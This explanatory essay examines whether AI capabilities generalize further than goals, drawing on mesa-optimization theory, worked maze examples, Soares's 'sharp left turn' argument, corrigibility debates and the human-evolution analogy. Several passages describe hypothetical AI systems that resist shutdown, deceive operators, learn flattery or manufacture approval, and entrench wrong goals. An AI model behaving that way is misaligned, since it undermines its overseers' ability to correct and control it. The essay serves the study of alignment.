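# Whether AI capabilities generalize further than goals, and whether that depends on the two being separate parts

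## Goal, search and the claim that one generalizes further

The claim that AI capabilities generalize further than goals is about how trained AI systems behave in situations unlike their training. A system's skill would carry over, but its goal would stay tied to something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training, so the system would competently pursue an end that nobody chose. Nate Soares's forecast of a "sharp left turn" in AI development rests on this claim. The usual illustrations are human evolution and a video-game agent that ran past the coin it had been trained to reach.

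The claim that capabilities generalize further than goals came from a picture of capable systems in which one part scores outcomes and another searches for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. This picture, the objective–search split, fits some real systems exactly, because engineers built them that way. Researchers disagree about whether it fits language models, and about how much of the claim still holds if it doesn't.

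### Training and its limits

Developers of modern AI systems choose a score rather than writing out the rules a system should follow. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve that score. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated maze, and a reward function scores what happens there. Training makes behavior that earned reward more likely.

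The score covers only the situations that came up in training. When later situations differ systematically from those, researchers call the change a distribution shift and the new situations out of distribution. A rule that never failed in the training situations can fail in the new ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs by the rule that white means dog, which happened to work on its training data. Whiteness was a proxy, meaning a feature that matched the intended one in training but may not match it elsewhere.

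That example doesn't require any wrong labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in its glossary. In goal misspecification, developers specify an objective that poorly captures what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalizes wrongly. The claim that capabilities generalize further than goals concerns misgeneralization, so it would still apply even if developers gave perfect feedback.

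### Objectives outside the system and inside it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal process, not on how useful the result is. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer rather than by the cap.

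A training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible settings of a network. The network it produces may also be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a network, such as the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer's search uses to rank options.

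Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training scores only what the network does, so any mesa-objective that leads to good enough behavior in the training situations will score well enough.

Both of these differ from the behavioral objective, which is the goal that best explains what a system does, whatever is inside it. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behavior. Every object trivially has a behavioral objective, since even a bottle cap can be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The concept is useful when a short description of a goal predicts a lot of behavior.

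A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but differ in some other environment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a pseudo-aligned system may skillfully pursue an unintended goal outside the training distribution: "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The later argument that capabilities generalize further than goals derives from this sentence, which describes only a possibility.

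### The split as a formula

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a kind of agent in which the two parts are easy to point at. It has a learned transition model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, which predicts how much reward a state brings. Reduced to a single step, the agent picks its action like this:

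$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s')$$

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s' is a possible next state. P gives the probability of each next state, and R gives its score. For each available action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible next state by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

PlaNet, from 2018, is one such agent. It estimates the current state from its observations, generates many candidate sequences of actions, and uses its transition model, P, to predict where each would lead. It then adds up the reward that its reward model, R, predicts along the way and shifts its next batch of candidates toward the sequences that scored best. P and R are separate learned models, and in principle an engineer could replace R and leave P unchanged.

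In this picture, skill depends on P and on the search over actions. The search can fail by itself. For example, a robot with a perfect R may still do badly in a new setting because there are too many possible movements to examine. In a small enough maze, the search doesn't have this problem, and only P and R can go wrong.

### A maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to a blue door or, just as reliably, to a red object. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

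This example uses invented numbers to show how each outcome arises. The agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a blue door with probability 0.9, and the right corridor leads to a red barrel with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each corridor leads to a dead end.

Suppose first that P is accurate and that R has learned "red", so the barrel scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Going left is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0. Going right is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The agent turns right and usually arrives at the barrel. It predicted correctly and chose the best option by its own scoring.

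Suppose that R is correct, with any door scoring 1, and that P is faulty. In this maze, the learned P nearly swaps the two corridors. It gives the left corridor a 0.2 chance of the door and a 0.7 chance of the barrel, and the right corridor a 0.7 chance of the door and a 0.2 chance of the barrel. The agent therefore values left at 0.2 and right at 0.7. It turns right again, this time because it wrongly expects to find the door there.

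| Learned P | Learned R | Value of left | Value of right | Choice | Real chance of a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | "door" | 0.9 | 0 | left | 0.9 |
| accurate | "red" | 0 | 0.9 | right | 0 |
| faulty | "door" | 0.2 | 0.7 | right | 0 |
| faulty | "red" | 0.7 | 0.2 | left | 0.9 |

The agent with both parts wrong reaches the door nine times in ten because its errors cancel. If its P is corrected, it will go to the barrel instead. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that a better transition model usually reduces incompetent behavior but can make matters worse if the reward model has a systematic bias, since the agent then plans more ably toward the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "suboptimality alignment" for good behavior that depends on a mistake. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans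 well only until its world model improves, because the model wrongly treats dirt as destroyed once the robot has cleaned it up.

### Two dimensions of robustness

Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how much performance a system keeps when conditions change. By that measure, the two agents that turn right are equally bad. In *2-D Robustness* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, proposed measuring robustness along two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", which gives four combinations. A system can keep both its skill and its intended goal. It can keep the goal but lose the skill, and then it pursues the goal badly. It can lose both, and then its behavior is mostly confused, though occasionally lucky, as in the last row of the table. Finally, it can keep the skill but lose the goal.

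Mikulik considers this last combination the more dangerous one in general. A confused system does little that requires sustained effort against obstacles. A system that stays capable while pursuing the wrong objective may treat people as obstacles, and it might hinder attempts to shut it down if its skills extend to those situations. More robustness is therefore not always better, and Mikulik would rather some systems became totally confused in a new situation than stayed competent. A commenter on the note adds that capability failures should shrink as systems grow, while alignment failures may get worse.

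The ranking usually holds, but not always. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that agents which plan with a learned model can exploit the model's errors, with potentially catastrophic results. A planner looks for the action with the highest predicted score, and an action can score highest because the model is wrong about it, as the right-hand corridor did. An incompetent controller of a heavy machine can do great harm without any stable wrong goal, but it will not work around the people who try to stop it.

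A harder problem is that, as Mikulik concedes, there is no agreed way to measure the two axes. As the table shows, an observer who sees an agent turn right at this one fork cannot tell whether its R or its P is wrong. Observing the agent in many varied mazes would help, because an agent with the "red" R would keep arriving at red things, whereas one with the faulty P would end up in all sorts of places. But this test works only if errors in P are irregular. An agent whose P was wrong in a regular way could look exactly like one with a different goal.

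### Which part fails first

Nothing in the formula makes P more likely than R to generalize. Training produces both, and either can be wrong in a new situation. With the objective–search split, capabilities can therefore generalize while goals do not, or the reverse. Anyone who expects the first outcome must also assume that whatever makes P and the search good in training keeps them good elsewhere, and that nothing does the same for R.

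One argument for this premise starts from the nature of search. Stored habits must be prepared in advance for every kind of situation, while a search works out an answer for the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. Training has a fixed budget B of optimization, which it can spend on tuning habits for N different kinds of situation or on building a search that does an amount x of work at run time, at a cost f(x). Each situation then receives

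$$\frac{B - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If B = 1000 and f(x) = 50x, then with 10 kinds of situation the total is 100 − 4x, which is highest with no search. With 100 kinds it is 10 + 0.5x, which is highest when the whole budget goes into search. Varied training thus favors systems that compute their actions afresh, which is also desirable in an unfamiliar setting. The objective, by contrast, carries over unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues call their model's assumptions questionable, and a fresh search still needs a P that holds in the new setting.

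A stronger argument concerns P itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input, where a goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals. They prove that if such an agent's success rate always stays within a fraction δ of the best possible, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. Their procedure offers the agent either-or goals and notes which alternative it goes for, since a competent agent will go for the likelier one. The error in a reconstructed probability P is at most

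$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with true probability 0.5 and a flawless agent, the reconstruction is accurate to within 0.1 when n is 51 and to within 0.05 when n is 201. Long-range competence at many goals thus forces P toward one particular target, the real world, whichever goal the agent has at the moment. (For agents that plan only one step ahead, the same authors prove that no such reconstruction is possible.)

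R has no comparable target. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that an earlier theorem of this type takes the agent's goal as given, and they add a theorem about which goal the agent learns. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation, as in the red door example. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, a training method that does not distinguish among agents that do perfectly in training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal in other situations.

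Together these results support the asymmetry but do not establish the full premise. Richens and colleagues assume competence and derive an accurate P. They do not show that an agent competent in training will have an accurate P somewhere new, which is the point in dispute. In practice P often fails first; learning an accurate model of a complex environment is a persistent problem in the field. P and R can also fail together. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, observes that engineers can safely learn dynamics and reward separately only if the dynamics model is accurate. If P is flawed, the planner uses R to score imagined states that never occur in reality, and an R that is accurate on real states may be badly wrong on those.

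The result of Friedl and colleagues assumes that training is "indifferent", but real training methods have biases, and a bias can favor the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to the red-door example. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. Then they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one each of the 108 agents reached first, over 276 pairings. Shape tended to matter more than color, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of network. An agent with that bias might well go to the blue door. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, so the order of training mattered as well as its content.

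The agents' choices were also orderly. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairings held back from the fitting, even though training had not required any consistency between objects that never appeared together. The agents could evidently still walk through mazes after the change, but the change was to the objects, so the experiment tested their goals far more severely than their skill.

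### Whether there is a goal inside

A list of 24 scores summarizes most of what each of Brown and Young's agents does, although nobody built a separate R into them. Such a list might describe something in the network or only the network's behavior. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) distinguish two positions on this question in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Goal realism is the view that a system's goals are real inner causes of its behavior. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals only summarizes patterns in behavior. On this second view, the system has learned many habits, each active in its own circumstances, and people may find it convenient to describe them together as pursuit of a goal.

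Belrose and Pope defend reductionism and reject the idea of a goal slot, a part that holds the goal and that one could rewrite while leaving the skills intact. They argue that keeping goals and skills fully separate is inefficient, because the system must then store knowledge that would serve goals it does not have. If they are right, an accurate P with a wrong R is a poor model of how most trained networks go wrong. A network could still act competently toward an unintended end, but the explanation would have to be the habits that the new situation triggers.

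## Nate Soares's argument for a sharp left turn

The best-known argument that capabilities generalize further than goals comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Its wording suggests that trained networks have a goal slot, so the argument could fail if they don't. Soares predicts that some AI system will eventually become good at fields far from anything in its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will then be able to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He calls this the sharp left turn, and predicts that the system's alignment, meaning whatever had kept it doing what its developers intended, will fail at the same time.

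Soares's sharp left turn happens when an AI gains intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees don't. The AI could get there by rewriting its own code to become smarter, but it wouldn't have to. Soares notes that humans far outdo other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains. Such a system wouldn't need to be trained for its most impressive feats, just as people landed on the Moon without anyone first breeding generations of rocket engineers.

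### The OpenMind story

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments. The systems easily learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. OpenMind also trains them to let certain characters, who stand for the operators, remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, as practice in having little impact on the world. It gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn the correct answers as easily as anything else. The staff conclude that they got lucky and alignment was easy.

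Then one system takes the sharp left turn, and some of its training carries over to new domains better than the rest. OpenMind had trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely. Soares argues that this correction holds because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. The training to accept shutdown fails, in his account, because being shut down interferes with almost any goal. The system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators when deception is useful.

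Soares's standard for real success is a test devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. The AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cells on a plate, and then do nothing else. This takes great skill, because the AI has to copy cells, and it takes control over the AI's goal, because an AI with that skill could do so much else. An AI that then stops is probably corrigible, MIRI's word for a system that lets people correct it and shut it down.

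By this standard, OpenMind's results are almost worthless as evidence, and Soares made the same point in advance about real systems. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't imply that a much cleverer chimpanzee would give up its hunger drive once it understood what hunger was for. In the same way, a language model's good answers to moral questions show only that it can learn the answers. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

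Soares concedes that this makes the forecast awkward to test, since most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared. He could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when systems reach them. This is a real weakness, because without thresholds fixed beforehand, a believer can always say that current models haven't reached the turn yet.

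### The argument in five premises

Soares admits to summarizing the view instead of arguing for it. As a set of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Many different training tasks teach the same general skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work.
2. Some system will eventually have enough of these skills to succeed far outside its training situations.
3. The same general skills can serve very different goals.
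4. Nothing pulls a system's goal toward the intended one as strongly as training pulls its skills toward general competence.
5. A generally competent system has reasons, whatever its goal, to get around constraints such as accepting shutdown.

It follows that, unless someone solves the problem first, the skills will spread to new situations and the intended goal and constraints will not.

Soares illustrates the first two premises with an "attractor well", a hollow into which a ball rolls from many starting points. He compares it to arithmetic. Four people can pool and divide their apples in endless ways, but the same few laws govern every case, so a learner would pick up the same arithmetic from almost any collection of apple problems. In his view, general competence is similar. But the well has "a free parameter", the goal the system is optimizing for, and Soares sees no comparable well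 around the goals that developers want.

Soares's argument requires the goal to be a "free parameter" only in the sense that training could have produced equally skilled systems with different goals. It doesn't require that the goal can be swapped in the finished system, which would take a separate part that holds the goal. Similarly, a child can grow up equally articulate in French or Japanese, depending on the surroundings, though no part of the adult's brain holds the language and nothing else.

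| Premise | Does it need a goal slot? | What it needs in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks teach the same skills | No | Tasks with a common structure |
| Skills reach far beyond training | No | Skills that rest on general principles |
| Skills can serve many goals | Only if "free" means swappable in a finished system | Different possible trainings that lead to equal skill and different goals |
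| Nothing pulls the goal to the intended one | No | Training that leaves the goal underdetermined |
| Competence undermines constraints | Something close to one | A goal that is distinct from the constraints and stronger than they are |

Belrose and Pope's objection damages the premise about constraints. Soares calls trained constraints "patches", which suggests that the real goal lies underneath them. But if a network consists of many habits, accepting shutdown is one of those habits, and there may be no deeper goal that would lead the network to discard it. For the premise to hold, the system needs some aim that persists across situations and outweighs the rest. It doesn't strictly need a full goal slot, since a person with one consuming ambition may shed an inhibition that gets in its way.

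Yudkowsky gives the strongest reasons for thinking that such an aim would prevail. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list from earlier in 2022 of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, he points out that a machine can't bring anyone coffee, or do almost any other errand, if it has been shut down. So he compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a system that has worked out arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The exception might hold on problems like those in training but would probably break on new ones. MIRI also tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. That failure is stronger evidence about agents that maximize a single score than about networks of habits.

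### Yudkowsky's version: "reality hits back"

In item 21 of the same list, Yudkowsky defends the premise that no similar pull draws a system toward the intended goals. Questions such as what the environment is like, or which actions have which effects, have something like a single right answer. If a system has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, so "reality hits back" and gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, corrects the belief. But many different goals are internally consistent, and gradient descent doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the intended one on every test case, however much the two differ elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far".

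The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Friedl and colleagues later formalized parts of this contrast. But training also fails to correct false beliefs about situations that never came up in it. Yudkowsky addresses this in item 22 with the claim that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, so that when training corrects some beliefs and methods, the untested ones improve too. He sees no simple core of alignment that could do the same for goals. His main evidence is that humans invented contraception even though natural selection had favored reproduction, a case that needs separate examination.

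None of this requires the AI to have a separate part that holds its goals. A habit that would do harm only in untested situations is just as likely to go uncorrected as the "utility function" Yudkowsky writes about.

### Description length and the rest of Kumar's list

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, thought neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had argued for the claim in much detail. Later in 2022 he collected nine arguments for it and seven against.

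The first item on the list is description length, the number of bits needed to state something in full. The laws behind general intelligence may have a much shorter description than the goal "do what the operators mean." A search that favors short descriptions would then find general intelligence before it found that goal.

A simplicity prior makes this more exact. It gives a rule that takes L bits to state a starting weight of 2 to the power −L. The odds between two goals, before any evidence, are therefore

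$$\frac{\Pr(g_1)}{\Pr(g_2)} = 2^{\,L(g_2)-L(g_1)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal takes 120 bits to specify and a proxy takes 100. The proxy then starts with odds of 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, over the intended goal. If both goals earn the same reward in every training situation, training doesn't change those odds. But a single situation where the two goals require different actions rules out the proxy, provided the feedback is correct. So the important comparison is between the intended goal and its rivals. If general intelligence takes fewer bits than any of these goals, it may be learned first, but that doesn't determine which goal is learned with it.

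One argument on Kumar's list against the numbers is that a system that already knows a great deal about people needs only a short pointer to what they want. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, cost millions of dollars to train and only thousands to adapt to summarizing texts. However, rival goals can have short pointers too. If "what the operators want" takes 15 bits to pick out within a rich model of the world, "what the operators will rate highly" may take 14. Odds of two to one against the intended goal are far better than a million to one, but the operators still need situations where the two goals lead to different behavior, and they need to rate that behavior correctly. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a rule that includes the mistakes predicts their ratings better than a rule that leaves them out.

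Kumar also records an objection to the contrast between reality and goals. Developers train on data about human preferences as well as data about the world, so training works against wrong goals too, and AI can help produce better preference data as it improves. One commenter replied that people notice a bad goal only through a signal such as their own approval on reflection, and that a strong enough optimizer will find the flaws in any such signal. On a hard task, almost any signal rewards skill, even a flawed one. Others in the discussion were more hopeful because they thought AI systems could help people check the work of other AI systems, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. Feedback would then improve as the systems became more skilled.

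Several of the arguments concern what developers will do. Supporters of the claim argue that capabilities bring more profit, that data about the world is easier to get than data about preferences, and that today's alignment methods are shallow and nobody will be able to refine them on highly capable systems. Opponents argue that companies will push hard in every valuable field, so progress in each should be smooth. They could then test their alignment methods on slightly weaker systems before relying on them for stronger ones. If the opponents are right, most of Soares's premises could still be true, but the turn would be gradual, and a company in OpenMind's position would see the shutdown training begin to fail while it could still respond.

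The remaining objections concern the kind of system the argument assumes. Perfect planning is computationally intractable, and feasible kinds of intelligence may have no obvious division between goals and capabilities, or may not be strongly goal-directed at all. Humans care about many things and rarely direct everything they do toward one of them, and goals in the wider world would be of little use in a program that designs chips. Like Belrose and Pope's objection, these points bear on whether the system would have a reason to fight its constraints. They don't affect the claims about shared skills and the underdetermined goal.

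### What lowers the loss

In August 2026, Lucius Bushnaq of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, restated the case in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. He left out the metaphor of the well and wrote less about superhuman planners. He accepts that training favors simple rules and that this helps skills carry over, but he claims that two other mechanisms also help skills and do little or nothing for values.

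Part of the argument concerns the loss, the error score that training reduces. Developers rarely know exactly what their training environment rewards, because labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and developers overlook some strategies. The best-scoring behavior is therefore rarely what they had in mind. Suppose raters judge answers in 100 conversations and prefer a flattering answer to a sincere one in 3 of them. Training then favors a network that flatters in exactly those 3 over one that is always sincere. Meanwhile, understanding the questions better would help both networks in nearly all 100 conversations.

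Developers' mistakes thus do much less damage to a model's skills than to its values. If a team means to train a model on weather records but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be poor at reciting weather data but will still learn other things. If a video game turns out to be much harder to control than the team expected, the model may learn the game slowly but get better at tracking long sequences. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a model cleverer. General skill lowers almost any loss, so training can improve it even when the data or objective is badly chosen, whereas instilling the intended values requires choosing them precisely.

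Bushnaq gives a case in which good values are a handicap. A model with something like human empathy might spend extra steps during training considering whether endless mathematics exercises are the right thing to do. It would lose out to a model with an odd objective more compatible with doing ten million calculus problems in a row. He expects the problem to grow as training relies more on long tasks in which the model has a lot of freedom, because developers will find it harder to guess which objectives score well.

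Most of this argument holds even if a network has no separate part for its goals. Raters who reward flattery will get flattery, whether it serves an inner objective or is just a habit that comes up in conversation. The calculus example is weaker because it sets one inner objective against another across the whole of training, as if empathy had to be active in every task or in none. A network of separate habits could show concern for people in conversation and do calculus without it, and training on calculus would then not select against that concern.

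Training also may not produce the network that would score best. One commenter on Kumar's list insisted that feedback shapes a network but need not become what the network pursues. If developers penalize an AI whenever they catch it in a lie, it might learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. The outcome depends on what the network was doing when it was penalized, not on what would achieve the lowest possible loss. Bushnaq's argument gives the direction in which training pushes a network, but it's hard to say how strong that push is when the gain from a bad habit is small.

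The failure this argument describes also begins earlier than the one in the OpenMind story. The flattering network learns the wrong thing during training, because the feedback is wrong, and keeps doing it afterward. Perfect feedback would greatly weaken the argument from loss, but not Bushnaq's other argument.

### Mistakes that correct themselves

Suppose a quirk of the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. The model has also learned a proper method for logarithms, since it must get the other digits right. Later it uses a wrong logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The result is inconsistent with something else, or the simulation does badly, so the model looks for the error, finds it, and ignores the pattern about the digit 2 the next time, without being retrained. If a model's flaws are small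 enough for it to notice that something has gone wrong, its own work on tasks will expose them.

Now suppose training was meant to teach the model to value being nice, but the raters also rewarded some sycophancy. The model comes to value things that seem nice and also, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this, Bushnaq sees no reason why it would drop the dependence value and keep the niceness. It might do that, drop the niceness, or merge the two into a new trait that nobody foresaw, depending on what it values at the time. The model can learn from a failed simulation that it has a false belief about logarithms, but not that it has the wrong values.

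Soares's argument about capabilities applies whether or not a model's goals are a separate part of it. A model made up of habits can have the habit of checking its answers, for instance by seeing whether a program runs. It does need some standard of success for the task, and it will find only the errors that keep it from meeting that standard. A model that never uses logarithms may never correct a wrong guess about them.

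The part about values changes more. If a system has a single R, as in the formula for the planning agent, nothing else inside it can conflict with R, and the system will use its skills to protect R from change. In a system with a collection of dispositions, the disposition for honesty may well conflict with the one for flattery, and the result could be better or worse than the starting point. No outside fact makes improvement more likely, so Bushnaq's central point, that values lack an external standard, holds for both kinds of system. But the argument implies a determined defense of the wrong goal only when the system's goal is fairly unified.

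### A system that wants to be corrected

One value, the wish to have the values that one's overseers intend, would supply the missing standard. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, built the best-known reply on this idea, and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the central passage. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if those are a distorted copy of its overseer's, the distortion persists. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even while its own copy is imperfect. If each round of correction removed half of the remaining error, ten rounds would leave less than a thousandth of the original error. Christiano describes a broad "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, the sort of well that Soares says doesn't exist.

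*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* accepts that capabilities generalize further than alignment but denies that this alone makes alignment extremely hard. The difficulty depends on how hard it is to build a system that robustly wants to stay aligned as it becomes more powerful. If developers can do that before capabilities take off, it doesn't matter how much further capabilities would otherwise have generalized. A reply to the post adds that a capable agent will use its abilities to preserve its current goals. If it knows that it has been wrong about certain things before, it can look for similar weaknesses in itself and avoid situations that would expose them. Growing capabilities therefore strengthen good alignment, but they also entrench bad alignment in an agent that starts outside the basin.

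Bushnaq grants that a model could come to want the values its trainers want it to have. But the trainers must first instill that desire cleanly enough that it dominates the model's decisions, and it is as easy to get slightly wrong as any other. For example, a model that wants its overseers' approval behaves like one that wants to satisfy their real preferences until it finds a way to manufacture approval. Yudkowsky adds, through his arithmetic analogy, that a corrigible disposition conflicts with the general reasons for avoiding shutdown.

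In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects to the image of a basin itself. Gillen describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find problems, understand them and devise fixes. Corrigibility is useful because an agent without it has incentives to interfere with that work. On this description, much of the correction comes from people, so the agent doesn't settle into place on its own as a ball in a well does.

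A commenter elsewhere offered a better comparison, a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe accepts commands to reprogram itself, they can repair nearly any other fault, and many different programs will work. If they ever upload a program that stops it from accepting commands, they lose it permanently. So the basin may tolerate most kinds of error but not one that stops the system from accepting correction.

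The reply that corrigibility has a basin of attraction doesn't require a separate component for goals either. A habit of deferring to people could be enough, if the system showed it in enough situations. The habit works only if the overseers are still there to defer to and the system consults them before it acts on something new.

### How much the AI learns unsupervised

In early 2025 Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about how future AI will learn. People developed mathematics and science by generating ideas, keeping the ones that held up, and building on them. This process had no limit, and nobody outside it checked the results. An AI that could do this by itself would keep changing its own situation, because every discovery brings new options and new ways of thinking. Its skills would survive the changes, since the methods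 of inquiry that worked in seventeenth-century physics also work in modern biotechnology. Its values would also have to survive the changes, but nothing would check whether they did.

Beren Millidge's opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, fits an AI that learns alongside people. It is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, can't make a super-plague but is firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that preference from people long before anyone had the skill. When an AI and its users discover something together, the users can say what they think of it before the AI goes further.

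A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that capabilities grow gradually, so methods that keep one model aligned should also work on a slightly better one. Byrnes replied that people 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any outside designer enlarging their brains or choosing their lessons. This kind of learning increases capability in a different way than a bigger training run does. He doesn't expect the change to happen overnight, and guesses it would take perhaps a couple of years.

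Byrnes judged that the public models of the time did not learn in this way to any significant degree. AI systems have since begun to settle long-open problems in mathematics, so his judgment may no longer hold for the best ones. Mathematics is a special case, however, because software can check proofs. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, could improve without people for a similar reason: its built-in rules determined the result of every game. No such software can check whether people would approve of something that nobody has been able to do before.

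## Human beings and natural selection

Soares and Yudkowsky both support the claim with one historical case, human evolution. In the analogy, natural selection is the training algorithm, and the human brain is the network it produced. The base objective is inclusive genetic fitness. In its simplest form, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Inclusive fitness also counts the help it gives to others who carry the same genes. The learned goals are what people actually want, such as food, sex, children and the respect of their neighbors. In the conditions in which humans evolved, these were proxies for fitness, because people who pursued them tended to leave descendants. Modern life, with its supermarkets and clinics, is outside the training distribution.

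Soares compares ancestral apes, which couldn't reason about genetic fitness, with modern humans, who can. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Humans understand fitness but haven't adopted it as a goal. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about descendants. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether readers would give up their enjoyment of sights, as a fitness maximizer would if that raised its fitness. He grants that small changes to human psychology probably wouldn't raise fitness by much, because selection would already have made any that did. Still, Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that if people explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

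In a 2026 post for Goodfire, Bushnaq argues that people correct their flawed capabilities but leave alone the desires that no longer do what evolution "designed" them for. Adrenaline helped people escape from tigers, but it can ruin a math test. Students know this and try to stay calm because they want to do well. The desire for sex also serves reproduction less well now that people have condoms, but hardly anyone tries to fix that.

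However, people do correct some desires. Byrnes mentions people who take Ozempic because they dislike their hunger, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. They change a drive when it interferes with something else they want, just as the student does with adrenaline. Hardly anyone changes a desire or a reflex to have more descendants. The examples therefore support Bushnaq's view that a mind corrects itself according to its current aims, but they don't show that desires are harder to change than reflexes.

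### Pope's objection: the leap came from culture

Quintin Pope doesn't think we can learn anything about AI from the human case. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that human capabilities rose suddenly because humans escaped a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. Humans got around this by teaching their children, so each generation could start from what the last one had learned.

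Pope gives a rough calculation of how much this mattered. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. An update in a brain and a change in a gene pool aren't really the same unit, but the gap is so large that even a quite crude comparison supports the point.

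Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network that does the thinking. Pope argues that to reproduce the leap in human capabilities, developers would have to build an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He argues that nobody would do this even to maximize capabilities, because it wastes computing power. He thinks AI could still advance very quickly by other routes, such as doing AI research, but expects these to be less abrupt and easier to test in advance.

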